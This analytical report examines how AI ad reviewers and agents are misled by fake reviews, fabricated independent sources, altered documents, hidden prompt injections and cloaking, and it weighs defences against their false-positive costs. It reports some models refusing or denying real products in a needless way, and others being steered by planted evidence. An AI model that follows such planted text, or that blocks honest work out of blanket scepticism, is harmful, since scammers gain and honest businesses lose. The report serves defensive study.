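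Fake reviews are easy to get. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes open markets, often on Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps. Specialised websites do the same on a larger scale, coordinating individuals or bots. The report focuses on the harm to shoppers and honest businesses, but an AI ad reviewer that reads the same reviews would be exposed to the same fraud.

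Outside evidence can mislead a model even when nobody planted it. Kaur and colleagues compared ReDence with an earlier system, ScamFerret, on a site that offered a free backpack in the name of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods. ScamFerret searched the web and found Trustpilot reviews of an unrelated company with a similar name, as well as a real promotion by the maker of the backpack. It counted both as possible signs of legitimacy and classed the site as not malicious.

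ReDence examined the site itself more closely. The page had comments from people who said their backpacks had arrived, but their names didn't link to profiles and the reaction buttons did nothing. A countdown that was supposed to end the offer started again instead. When ReDence completed the survey and claimed the prize, the site asked for credit card details.

This is one case, chosen by ReDence's developers, and ScamFerret ran on older models. The mistake still matters because scammers could easily exploit it. A scammer who picks a name close to that of a well-reviewed company gets some favourable search results without writing any fake reviews. A reviewer therefore has to establish that a review is about the right seller before asking whether it is genuine.

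### When hidden instructions fail and false evidence succeeds

Several studies from 2026 measure how language models handle false or unreliable sources. They tested related systems, such as search assistants, fact-checkers and shopping agents, but not ad reviewers, so their success rates don't show how many bad ads would get through. The studies do show which kinds of false evidence models have trouble with.

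Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model could search the web, but the researchers had replaced up to three of the top ten results with fake pages that promoted a product or service. The share of attacks that led a model to recommend the promoted product or service ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

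Instructions hidden in a page worked in only 0.3 per cent of cases on average, while three fake sources that appeared to agree independently worked in 24.8 per cent. Hidden instructions misled Gemini 3 Flash 2.3 per cent of the time, but a false factual statement hidden in the same place misled it 18.2 per cent of the time, which helps to explain the gap. Chen, Ren and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse suspicious instructions, which false evidence does not contain.

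The experiment assumed that the fake pages had already reached the top of the search results. That is a generous assumption for a question like which antivirus program to buy, because a fake page would have to outrank many established ones. It may be realistic for an unknown furniture shop that hardly anyone has written about, because a search for its name could return mostly pages that its owner wrote or paid for.

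A reviewer can also fail by being too sceptical. In an additional test, the researchers asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent program. When the search results were genuine, GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a way of installing such add-ons existed. When the researchers planted three sources praising an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time. An ad reviewer that behaved like Claude in this test would reject honest businesses it had never heard of, while one that behaved like GPT-5.4-mini would approve fake ones.

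Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, studied fact-checking, which is closer to ad review in that the model has to judge a claim instead of recommending something. They gave models 638 claims with three documents each, and replaced none, one, two or all three with misleading ones. The models had to give each claim one of five labels ranging from "true" to "false", or a sixth label, "uncertain".

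In one version of the attack, the researchers took real documents and changed key facts, such as a date, an amount or the name of an organisation. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the right label for 52.7 per cent of the claims with genuine documents, 39.2 per cent with one altered document, 30.4 per cent with two and 8.8 per cent with three. The first figure is low partly because the label had to match exactly, so "mostly true" was wrong if the answer was "true". The last is below the roughly 17 per cent that random guessing among six labels would give, which means the false documents were steering the model towards wrong labels rather than just confusing it.

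STEEL, one of the fact-checking methods tested, assesses the evidence in several stages and is fairly good at spotting instructions. Running on GPT-5.4, it was right 53.9 per cent of the time with genuine documents, 42.8 per cent when all three documents contained an instruction to pick a particular label, and only 6.3 per cent when all three were altered documents. A platform that tested its reviewer model only with hidden instructions could therefore trust it far too much.

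The equivalent in ad review might be a real inspection report altered to carry another company's name. It would look right because nearly all of it would be accurate. PublicTrade did something similar with its company number, and catching it required checking the register instead of relying on the site's version.

### Three favourable pages, or one?

In a further experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Chen, Ren and colleagues varied the number of fake pages. When the pages appeared to come from different sources, the attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time with one page, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Adding copies of a page from the same source made no real difference.

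Several independent sources deserve more weight than one, but the same researchers had produced all of these. The model responded to the number of apparent sources without confirming that they were independent.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition alone can make a model prefer a claim from a source it would otherwise rank lower. They gave 13 models with downloadable weights two conflicting claims about an invented person, product or organisation and made them choose. Most models preferred a government agency's claim to a social media account's, but all 13 preferred the account's claim when the same account made it twice. Attributing a single copy to two accounts had much less effect, so the models seem to have responded more to the repeated text than to the number of sources.

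The two studies' results differ for copies from a single source. This may be because of the models or the task, since Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two answers, while the search agents wrote open-ended recommendations. Either way, a scammer who posts the same praise on three sites under three names gets both repetition and the appearance of separate sources.

A calculation shows how much the independence of the sources matters. Suppose that 20 per cent of advertisers like the garden furniture shop are frauds, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4. The reviewer finds three favourable pages, and each is the kind of page that is twice as likely to exist for an honest seller as for a fraudulent one. Suppose also that the pages are independent, meaning that among honest sellers, and likewise among frauds, having one such page doesn't make the others any more likely. Each page then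 halves the odds of fraud:

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/32

If the chance of fraud starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent favourable page halves the odds, three such pages reduce them to 1 to 32, a 3 per cent chance. But if one person wrote a review and two other sites copied it, the three pages count as one piece of evidence, so the odds fall only to 1 to 8, an 11 per cent chance. If a fraudster could produce all three pages as easily as an honest seller could get them, they are not evidence of honesty, and the chance of fraud stays at 20 per cent.

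The reviewer sees the same three pages in each case, but a platform that held back every ad with more than a 5 per cent chance of fraud would run this one only if it treated the pages as independent. If fraudsters bought such pages in bulk, and so were more likely than honest sellers to have them, finding the pages should make the reviewer more suspicious. A single piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear for a fraudulent ad as for an honest one would raise the chance of fraud from 20 to 33 per cent.

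A reviewer needs to know how hard each piece of evidence is to fake and whether several pieces have a common origin. Identical wording or a shared phone number on supposedly unrelated sites sometimes reveals a common origin. ReDence's larger model found two suspicious sites through a shared company number. But a careful scammer can avoid leaving such clues, and a genuine press release also produces identical wording on many sites.

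Unfavourable evidence can mislead a reviewer in the same way. A competitor could post false complaints about the furniture shop, and a reviewer that counted them as independent would produce a false positive.

### Judging sources and figures

A reviewer could also give more weight to reliable sources, if the model can tell which they are. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in about 670,000 trials with 13 models. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a news site gave a particular figure, and asked again. They used 132 real news sites already rated for reliability and popularity, and checked whether models changed their answers more for the reliable ones.

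A site's reliability had little effect on how much the models changed their answers. The correlation between the two was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When two sites made the same claim, a model changed its answer more for the more reliable site about 51 or 52 per cent of the time. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, which was still small. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that led them away from the truth, but no better at telling sources apart.

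This seems to contradict the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that models distinguish more readily between broad types of source, such as an agency and an anonymous account, than between individual news sites. If so, someone planting evidence would benefit from making it appear to come from a type of source the model favours.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated moderately with the expert scores (0.41), but the models made little use of them, as the correlation between reliability and the size of the change rose only to 0.09. GPT-5 was among the newest models in the study, so current ones may do better. The study also covered only news sites, and models may be worse at judging the small review sites and directories that mention an advertiser.

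Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they do with it. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source disagreed with the others and backed its figure with a plausible method and statistics. In some versions, the statistics were impossible. For instance, a sample of 2,400 customers supposedly gave an estimate of 75 per cent with a margin of error spanning only 0.06 percentage points in total, when it should have spanned about 3.5.

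When the researchers showed models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the problem at least 95 per cent of the time. This doesn't make them good reviewers, because they also found fault with every valid claim and often missed subtler impossibilities. Their ability to spot the problem made little difference in the group chat, where adding impossible statistics to the source's message added about 74 per cent as much influence as adding valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the narrow range in 29 per cent of its written reasoning but still relied on the source in about half of those cases.

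Pradhan and Goley tried to fix this with better prompts. They measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources and 1 means it adopted the dissenting source's figure. The table shows the results for two of the six models. In the first prompt, they told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. In the second, they listed the exact checks to perform, which a real reviewer couldn't do without knowing the flaw in advance.

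| Model and type of statistics | No special prompt | Told to verify statistics | Told exactly what to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, impossible | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, valid | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, impossible | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, valid | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Whenever a prompt clearly lowered trust in impossible statistics, it also lowered trust in valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism". The term fits Sonnet under the general prompt, where valid statistics lost slightly more influence than impossible ones. It seems too strong for Opus, which the prompt made more selective. Opus's trust in impossible statistics fell by 0.24, while its trust in valid ones fell by only 0.05.

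In ad review, that drawback would affect honest advertisers. Telling a reviewer model to discount outside evidence may keep it from accepting a fake customer survey, but may also keep it from accepting real reviews that would have cleared a legitimate shop. Restricting the model to an approved list of sources has a similar drawback for businesses that those sources don't cover.

### Asking directly whether a site is a scam

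The studies so far used invented pages, documents and messages. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working copies of 363 reported scam sites, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison, then asked AI agents to do ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. An agent counted as deceived if it completed the final step, for example by paying or handing over a password. The six models, given no special warning, were deceived in 11 to 35 per cent of runs. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) also found that results varied widely between models. Across 6,156 shopping runs, nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time on average, but Claude Opus never did.

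Wu and colleagues also gave the same agents a task closer to an ad reviewer's job, asking them to look around a site and judge whether it was a scam. The agents recognised 97 per cent of the scams, including 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them earlier. They wrongly accused between 0 and 9 per cent of the legitimate sites, depending on the model. In a test with three of the models, a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams also cut deception during ordinary tasks by 24 percentage points. Evidently, the agents had been deceived in good part because they were concentrating on the task.

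The 97 per cent figure is still too optimistic for ad review, because the researchers made sure that every scam site displayed a warning sign before the final step. On about half of the sites, they had to add or complete the sign themselves. For instance, a rental page might state that the deposit would not count towards the rent. A shop that never ships its furniture need not show any such sign, and a reviewer would most want outside evidence in that case.

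ScamWorld also included a small test of fake trust signals, in which the researchers removed invented reviews, borrowed seals and made-up team pages from some of the scam sites. Deception rose by 5 percentage points and detection fell by 5, although both changes could be due to chance. Deception should have fallen if these signals had been persuading the agents, so the result doesn't support the idea that testimonials and seals on a scammer's own page fool current models. They may sometimes help the agents recognise the scam. The test doesn't show whether reviews on other sites would be more convincing, because the agents worked almost entirely within the scam sites.

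The researchers let two of the models consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs. ReDence, by contrast, makes outside checks part of its procedure, so it is more likely to find a false company number, but it will also come across more planted evidence.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, false information on the web has reached users of several AI products. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. More than half of those answers recommended the risky site, and only 9 per cent warned against it. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (Globes,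 2026) reports that chatbots and search engines have sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks.

These reports don't establish that anyone planted favourable evidence for the risky shops. The chatbots may have found the shops simply because their own pages matched the question. Landymore's article has a clearer example, in which a BBC journalist made up the claim that he was a champion hot dog eater and got ChatGPT to repeat it to other users. The demonstration was harmless, but it shows that a false claim can pass into a deployed system's answers.

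There appears to be no documented case of planted evidence getting an ad past a deployed reviewer model. The military glasses page, with its fabricated comments, shows only an attempt, and it also used hidden instructions. Scammers may not have needed planted evidence, since cloaking already works. It's also possible that nobody outside the platforms can detect such cases, because even when a scammer's fake reviews are public, only the platform can know whether its reviewer model read them before approving the ad.

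## Which defences help the reviewing system, and what do they cost?

The three assumptions behind retrieval trust can fail separately, so each needs its own defences. The table lists the main ones.

| Assumption | Defences | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The crawler fetched the page that users see | Varied and repeated visits, comparison with users' reports | More visits, and suspicion of honest sites that change or block crawlers |
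| The model treats page text only as material to judge | Marking text as untrusted, training models to rank instructions by source, adversarial training, strict output checks | Failed reviews, and honest text mistaken for an attack |
| The page's claims and the reputation behind them are sound | Verified identity, evidence the advertiser cannot write | Delays for new businesses with a short record |

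All of these defences can also stop honest ads. This cost is easy to underestimate, because honest ads far outnumber bad ones.

### What a 1 per cent error rate costs

Suppose a platform reviews a million ads, of which 1 per cent are bad. Its check has 95 per cent recall, so it catches 95 per cent of the bad ads, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so it also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones:

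- Bad ads stopped: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Bad ads missed: 10,000 − 9,500 = 500
- Honest ads blocked: 990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900

The check classifies about 99 per cent of all ads correctly, but more than half of the ads it blocks are honest. Some real systems wrongly flag a larger share of honest sellers. ReDence, the software that investigates suspected scam sites, wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of honest sites in its first test. At that rate, the check would wrongly flag about 31,000 honest ads.

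The effect of adding a second check of the same quality depends on how the platform combines the two. If their errors are independent, blocking an ad only when both checks flag it stops 9,025 bad ads and blocks 99 honest ones. Blocking an ad when either check flags it stops 9,975 bad ads but blocks about 19,700 honest ones. Real errors overlap, since both checks may wrongly flag a new shop because it has no reviews, so the true figures would lie between those for one check and those for two independent ones.

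The rarer the attack, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. If only ten of a million landing pages contain instructions for the reviewer model, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms and find at most ten real cases. Such a detector may still be useful, but it shouldn't be able to reject ads by itself.

### Marking the page as untrusted

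The simplest defence against injected instructions is to tell the model which text to distrust. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Amazon with AI agents on 90 tasks, such as settling a refund dispute after reading the buyer's evidence. With no defence, the planted text produced the outcome the attacker wanted in 17.0 per cent of runs, averaged over five models. Marking the outside text lowered this to 15.6 per cent, and repeating the user's request after each piece of outside text lowered it to 10.4 per cent. Neither measure made the agents worse at their ordinary work.

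The small effect of marking fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's style can outweigh its label. Fuller instructions may do more than marking. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models working as agents and found that hardening the instructions was the most effective single defence tested, although the effect on the agents' usefulness varied between models. More capable models were not necessarily more robust.

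### How InjectDefuser works

InjectDefuser is the defence that Koide and colleagues built for phishing detectors. It combines a more careful prompt with outside facts and a check on the answer, in three steps:

1. Prompt hardening. The software encloses the page's content in markers that contain a fresh random identifier, so the page's author can't forge the closing marker. It also splits the web address into its parts, which makes the real domain easier to see. The prompt describes everything between the markers as untrusted, tells the model never to follow instructions there, and rules out excuses such as research or staff training.
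2. Retrieval from an allowlist. A small language model reads the page's title and description and names the brand. The software looks for similar names in a database of genuine brands and adds their real domains to the prompt.
3. Output validation. The software checks that the answer has the expected format, with every required field and no extra ones. It repairs minor faults and flags serious ones as a possible injection.

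The table compares InjectDefuser with the detailed prompt the same researchers used as a baseline. The first pair of columns covers the 2,000 test pages with injected text. The second covers 200 cases in which the researchers put the injected text in the page's web address instead of on the page.

| Model | Attack success, text in page: detailed prompt | Text in page: InjectDefuser | Text in address: detailed prompt | Text in address: InjectDefuser |
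|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76.2% | 26.1% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 61.7% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With GPT-5, only five of the 2,000 attacks succeeded, all by making the model produce an unreadable answer. An ad platform that held the ad whenever the answer was unreadable would have approved none of the pages. With Llama, the same defence failed on more than three in five pages. A platform therefore can't assume that a defence's published success rate will hold for a different model.

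Koide and colleagues tested only the whole system, so it is hard to tell how much each step contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, so removing one would create an unrealistic design. The test probably favoured the allowlist, since the researchers filled it with the brands that appeared in their own data. They recommend that a deployed version use a much broader list of trusted sites, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

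An allowlist also helps only against impersonation. If the garden furniture shop trades under its own name and ships nothing, there is no genuine brand to compare it with. The list might have done harm with the fake Google Cloud console, because it would have given google.com as Google's real domain and the fake page was on sites.google.com.

Koide and colleagues point out that a model given strong warnings about injections may mistake ordinary text on a genuine site for one and classify the site as phishing. The allowlist is meant to prevent this by confirming that the brand owns the domain. It would help well-known brands most, but wouldn't protect a small shop that isn't on the list.

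InjectDefuser adds little computing time or expense. Its own processing took about 3 of the 14.65 seconds that GPT-5 needed per site, and its extra prompt text cost at least $0.00072 per page, or $720 per million pages. Most platforms would lose far more money by wrongly blocking a few thousand paying advertisers.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Training can build priorities into a model so that a prompt doesn't have to restate them every time. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to give instructions in the system message the highest priority, followed by those from the developer, the user and finally the output of tools, which would include a fetched web page. The rule is to start with all possible answers and keep those that satisfy the highest-ranking instruction, then apply each lower-ranking instruction only if at least one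 of the remaining answers satisfies it.

During training, a second model wrote messages that conflicted with the higher-ranking instructions, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them based on the results. Simple programs scored the answers. The researchers chose easy tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure would reflect the wrong priorities rather than a lack of ability.

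They then paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually of $510. The testers could refine their attacks as often as they liked. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one, although they made more attempts against the trained one (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33). When a second copy of the model checked the answers for violations, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent. An advertiser who can keep submitting new versions of an ad is in a similar position to these testers, so these results are more relevant than those from a test that allows one attempt.

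The training made the model slightly less pleasant to use in ordinary conversations, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent. The bigger danger was that the model would refuse needlessly. Its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83 when Guo and colleagues left out the exercises that penalised them. A reviewer model with the same fault might reject honest ads because their text looked like an attack.

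The ranking rule also leaves a gap, because the model may still follow a low-ranking instruction that doesn't conflict with any higher-ranking one. The rule covers an order to approve a forbidden product, which conflicts with the platform's policy, but it may not cover a suggestion to treat the seller's licence as already checked if the prompt doesn't include instructions for checking licences.

### SafeReview and adversarial training

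Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI systems that review academic papers, because authors sometimes hide instructions in their manuscripts. One model writes hidden text for a paper and is rewarded when the text raises the paper's score. The reviewer then trains on the altered papers and learns to prefer the review it gave the clean version. The two models train in turns, so the attacker adapts to each new version of the reviewer.

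The researchers trained on 500 papers from one conference and tested on 1,286 from another. The original reviewer accepted 30.1 per cent of weak papers without hidden text and 48.3 per cent with it. SafeReview accepted 38.2 per cent of those with hidden text, reversing a little more than half of the increase. A reviewer trained for only one round accepted 40.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the first round. Against a larger attacker model, the later rounds added even less, lowering the rate from 46.6 to 45.3 per cent.

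On papers that contained no attack, SafeReview's training reduced the share of good papers the reviewer rejected from 45.9 to 36.7 per cent, and the share of weak papers it accepted stayed about the same. These error rates are still very high by the standards of ad review. The attacks consisted of instructions, so the results don't show whether the same training would help against false claims.

For comparison, the researchers tried PromptGuard 2, a small model that detects injections, and rejected every paper in which it found one. This let through only 10.6 per cent of weak papers but also rejected 88.1 per cent of good ones, which Xin and colleagues call over-blocking. However, the good papers apparently contained hidden instructions too, and the rejection rates for good and weak papers were almost the same. The detector may therefore have found most of the injections. If so, the over-blocking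 comes from the rule of rejecting any paper with an injection, and the 88.1 per cent figure is not a false-positive rate for clean papers.

The same rule would be less troubling in ad review, where an advertiser who hides a demand for approval probably deserves rejection. It would still be unfair to an honest shop if someone else had added the demand, for instance in a customer comment or by hacking the site.

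### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and then fail once the attacker knows how it works. In *MINE* (2026), the researchers gave an attacker full knowledge of their own defence, then tried the resulting attacks on several others, using a task in which the model answered questions about a document. Two defences that rely on reminders or instructions in the prompt let 61 and 80 per cent of the attacks through. Two others kept the attack success rate low only by making the model disregard the document, and fewer than one in ten of its answers were correct. Similarly, an ad reviewer that ignored landing pages would be immune to text injected there, but it would miss most scams. MINE's own defence let through about 5 per cent of attacks on short documents and 23 per cent on longer ones.

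Newer commercial models do much better, at least in their developers' tests. Anthropic tested a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 against an attacker that rewrites its attempts. According to VentureBeat, attempts succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without added safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

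Those results are impressive, and they make the rates from 2025 models look dated. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. Browser agents are also a different target from ad reviewers. An attacker usually wants a browser agent to do something it was never asked to do, such as send an email, whereas an ad reviewer already has to approve or reject the ad, so the attacker only has to influence that decision.

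Attackers can also keep learning after the defence is finished. When Guo and colleagues froze their trained model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. The output monitor slowed the rise but did not stop it. Platforms would therefore need to repeat such tests, especially after changing the model or the prompt.

### Deciding what a page has the authority to settle

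The Amazon study is unusually relevant to ad review because its attacks interfered with the agent's existing task. In one case, the platform's order record listed $899.99 as refundable, but the buyer claimed $1,074.99 in the evidence. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, so issuing one didn't look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues classify such a claim as an injection even if it contains no command, because the buyer has no authority over the amount.

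This suggests that a reviewer's prompt should name the record that establishes what a landing page can't, such as whether the platform's compliance team has approved the ad or whether the shop holds a licence. The landing page can still establish what the shop offers and at what price. In the Amazon tests, when two of the models openly resisted planted text, they cited the designated record about 99 per cent of the time. But naming the record was not enough by itself, since the 17 per cent success rate came from tasks that already named it.

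One defence in that study is a filter that tries to remove planted instructions before the agent reads them. It cut the success rate of direct orders from 15.0 to 2.4 per cent, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time, down from 18.6. A similar gap remained after the researchers reworded the attacks to avoid detection. In trials with two of the models, the filter also removed legitimate material in 1.1 to 4.8 per cent of runs, which is at least as high as the false-positive rate in the million-ad example.

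A much stricter defence, CaMeL, records where each piece of information came from and uses only trusted fields to set important details, such as the amount of a payment. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, but the agents completed only 13.3 per cent of their ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent without CaMeL. The Amazon study did not test ad review, but an ad reviewer might lose less performance because it fills in the same short form every time, so a platform could specify in advance which source may complete each field.

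### Evidence the advertiser cannot write

Some false claims are about things a page does have the authority to describe. A shop is the natural source for its own delivery times, so only independent evidence will expose a lie about them. Customers' complaints, payment disputes, company registers and regulators' warnings are useful here because the shop doesn't write them. The reviewer still has to confirm that the record is about the right seller, as PublicTrade's borrowed company number showed.

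Verified identity makes it easier to connect an advertiser with such records and harder for a banned fraudster to return under another name. But someone can verify their identity with a genuine passport and still run a fake shop, and an account stays verified after somebody steals or rents it. A platform could ask for identity again when an established account suddenly changes its payment details, products and advertised sites. Honest companies make these changes too, but usually not all in the same week.

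Judging advertisers by their record hurts new businesses most, because an honest new shop has as short a record as a new scam. Limiting how many people see their ads, as Google does, hurts them less than rejecting the ads, but the first customers then take the risk for everyone else.

Thorough investigation is also slow. ReDence typically takes 44 seconds per site, so a million investigations would take about 12,000 hours of running time. A platform would therefore probably reserve such investigations for ads that other checks flag as doubtful.

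### Finding the page that users see

The system described in *PhishParrot* (2025) adapts its crawler's visits to each site in order to get past cloaking. The paper cites an analysis that found cloaking in 96.5 per cent of 2,933 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building phishing sites. Among 2,421 kits, about 82 per cent checked how the visitor's browser identified itself and 69 per cent checked the network address, as the 1Campaign service does.

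Sometimes the real page stays hidden whatever the crawler does. In such cases, *PhishLumos* (2025) examines the infrastructure around the page, such as its server, its address and any redirects. In one example, a suspicious domain redirected the scanner to the official website of a real organisation, and the system treated the mismatch as a warning. In another, the server refused the scanner, and the system combined that refusal with the server's network address and a range of dates to identify a campaign.

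Many honest sites block automated visitors, so a blocked crawler is weak evidence that an advertiser is dishonest. If an ad platform requires advertisers to let its crawler in, as OpenAI does, it can hold an ad whose page blocks the crawler without judging whether the advertiser is honest.

Comparing several copies of a page can also flag honest ads by mistake. Chen, Chen and Karray achieved a false-alarm rate of just under 1 per cent, which could still mean nearly 9,900 honest ads flagged in a million. The reviewing system should therefore revisit a page whose copies differ before rejecting the ad, and should keep visiting after approval at times the advertiser can't predict.

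Users can send the platform screenshots of pages that its crawler may not see. A person who clicked the ad used a connection that the scammer wanted to let in, so one screenshot may reveal more than a hundred visits from the platform's own network would. If the platform has kept the copy its crawler fetched, staff can compare the two. Staff can't rely on the report alone, since a competitor could send a false screenshot, but they can try to reproduce the visit from a similar location and device.

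### When should hidden text count as a warning?

Hidden text is a poor warning sign by itself, because honest pages contain it too, sometimes to tell AI companies not to copy their content. Even Unit 42's article about the military glasses page opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below it. A detector that looked only for hidden text would also miss many attacks, because visible plain text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 per cent.

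The meaning of a text matters more than its visibility, so it is more useful to ask whether an honest advertiser would have any reason to write it than whether it is hidden. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of ads are bad, and that a hidden demand for ad approval appears in one bad ad in a thousand and one honest ad in a million. Finding such a demand raises the chance that the ad is bad from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Finding a hidden notice against copying leaves the chance at 1 per cent if such notices are equally common among honest and bad advertisers.

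Hidden claims about the product fall in between. A list of search terms in the page's source is ordinary, if old-fashioned, marketing. A hidden statement that a regulator has licensed the shop is more suspicious, because a shop with a real licence would normally want its customers to see it.

When a page contains a suspicious passage, the platform can review the page with and without that text and compare the results. Nobody has reported this comparison for the glasses page. It requires a few extra reviews of a small number of pages. The platform shouldn't rely on the reviewer model to report the passage by itself. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 resisted 1,995 of the 2,000 attacks on test pages, but it explicitly mentioned an injection in its written reasons in only 871 cases.

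### When should a person decide?

Sending every flagged ad to a person would be expensive. In the million-ad example, the check flags 19,400 ads, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,600 hours. If staff judged nine in ten of them correctly, the number of honest ads blocked would fall from 9,900 to 990. But staff would also release 950 bad ads, raising the number running from 500 to 1,450.

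People are most useful when they can find out something the model couldn't. If two visits produced different pages, an employee can open the ad's link from another network. If the page contains a demand for approval, an employee can judge whether the advertiser or an outsider put it there. An unreadable answer may come from an ordinary software fault, so the system can run the review again and involve a person only if it keeps failing. Koide and colleagues warn that treating every such failure as proof of malice would produce false positives, which the system can avoid by holding the ad instead.

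A new shop with a clean page and no history is harder to judge, because an employee who reviews it may have no more evidence than the model had. Asking the shop for a supplier's invoice or proof of delivery would help more than a second opinion on the same page, although a determined fraudster can forge documents.

If staff see only flagged ads, they will never see the 500 bad ones that the check missed. If they also checked a random one in a hundred approved ads, they would review about 9,800, including about five bad ones. This would remove very few scams, but it would let the platform estimate how many it is missing, provided that staff receive the same pages as users.

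## What have platforms and regulators done, and what still gets through?

Google measures its ad review by the share of violating ads it stopped in time, rather than by an estimate of the ones it missed. Its *2025 Ads Safety Report* puts that share at more than 99 per cent. In December, Courington (2026), a Google vice president, repeated the figure to holiday shoppers in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*.

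In 2025, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, restricted 4.8 billion, suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, and blocked or restricted its ads on more than 480 million publisher pages. It also acted on over four times as many user reports as in 2024. None of these totals measures how many bad ads people saw.

### What the 99 per cent leaves out

In the headline version of the figure, Google claims to have stopped over 99 per cent of all policy-violating ads before anyone saw them. Elsewhere in the same report, Google is more exact and gives the figure as a share of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed. The calculation therefore leaves out any scam ad that Google approved and never detected.

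The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that Google stopped exactly 99 per cent of the ads it caught, or about 8.2 billion, before they ran. The numbers of missed ads are invented.

| Violating ads that Google never caught | Share of all violating ads stopped before running |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 83 million | 98% |
| 830 million | 90% |
| 8.3 billion | 49.5% |

Google could publish the same 99 per cent in all four cases. The last row only illustrates the arithmetic, and nothing suggests that the true number is close to it.

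Better review can also lower the figure. If Google had re-checked its running ads more thoroughly and caught another 100 million bad ones, its 99 per cent would have dropped to about 98. A platform that never re-checked approved ads and ignored every complaint could report 100 per cent.

Most of the 8.3 billion ads had little to do with scams. Google counts 755 million violations of its rules on personalised advertising, 373 million trademark violations and 354 million violations involving dating and companionship, though one ad can break several rules. It associates 602 million ads, about 7 per cent of the total, most closely with scams, but doesn't say how many of those it stopped in time. If it stopped 99 per cent of all the ads before they ran, up to 83 million ran before Google removed them. If all of those were scams, Google stopped 86 per cent of the scam ads it eventually caught.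 That is the extreme case, but scams probably make up more than 7 per cent of the late removals, because scammers disguise their ads more carefully than a shop that misuses a trademark.

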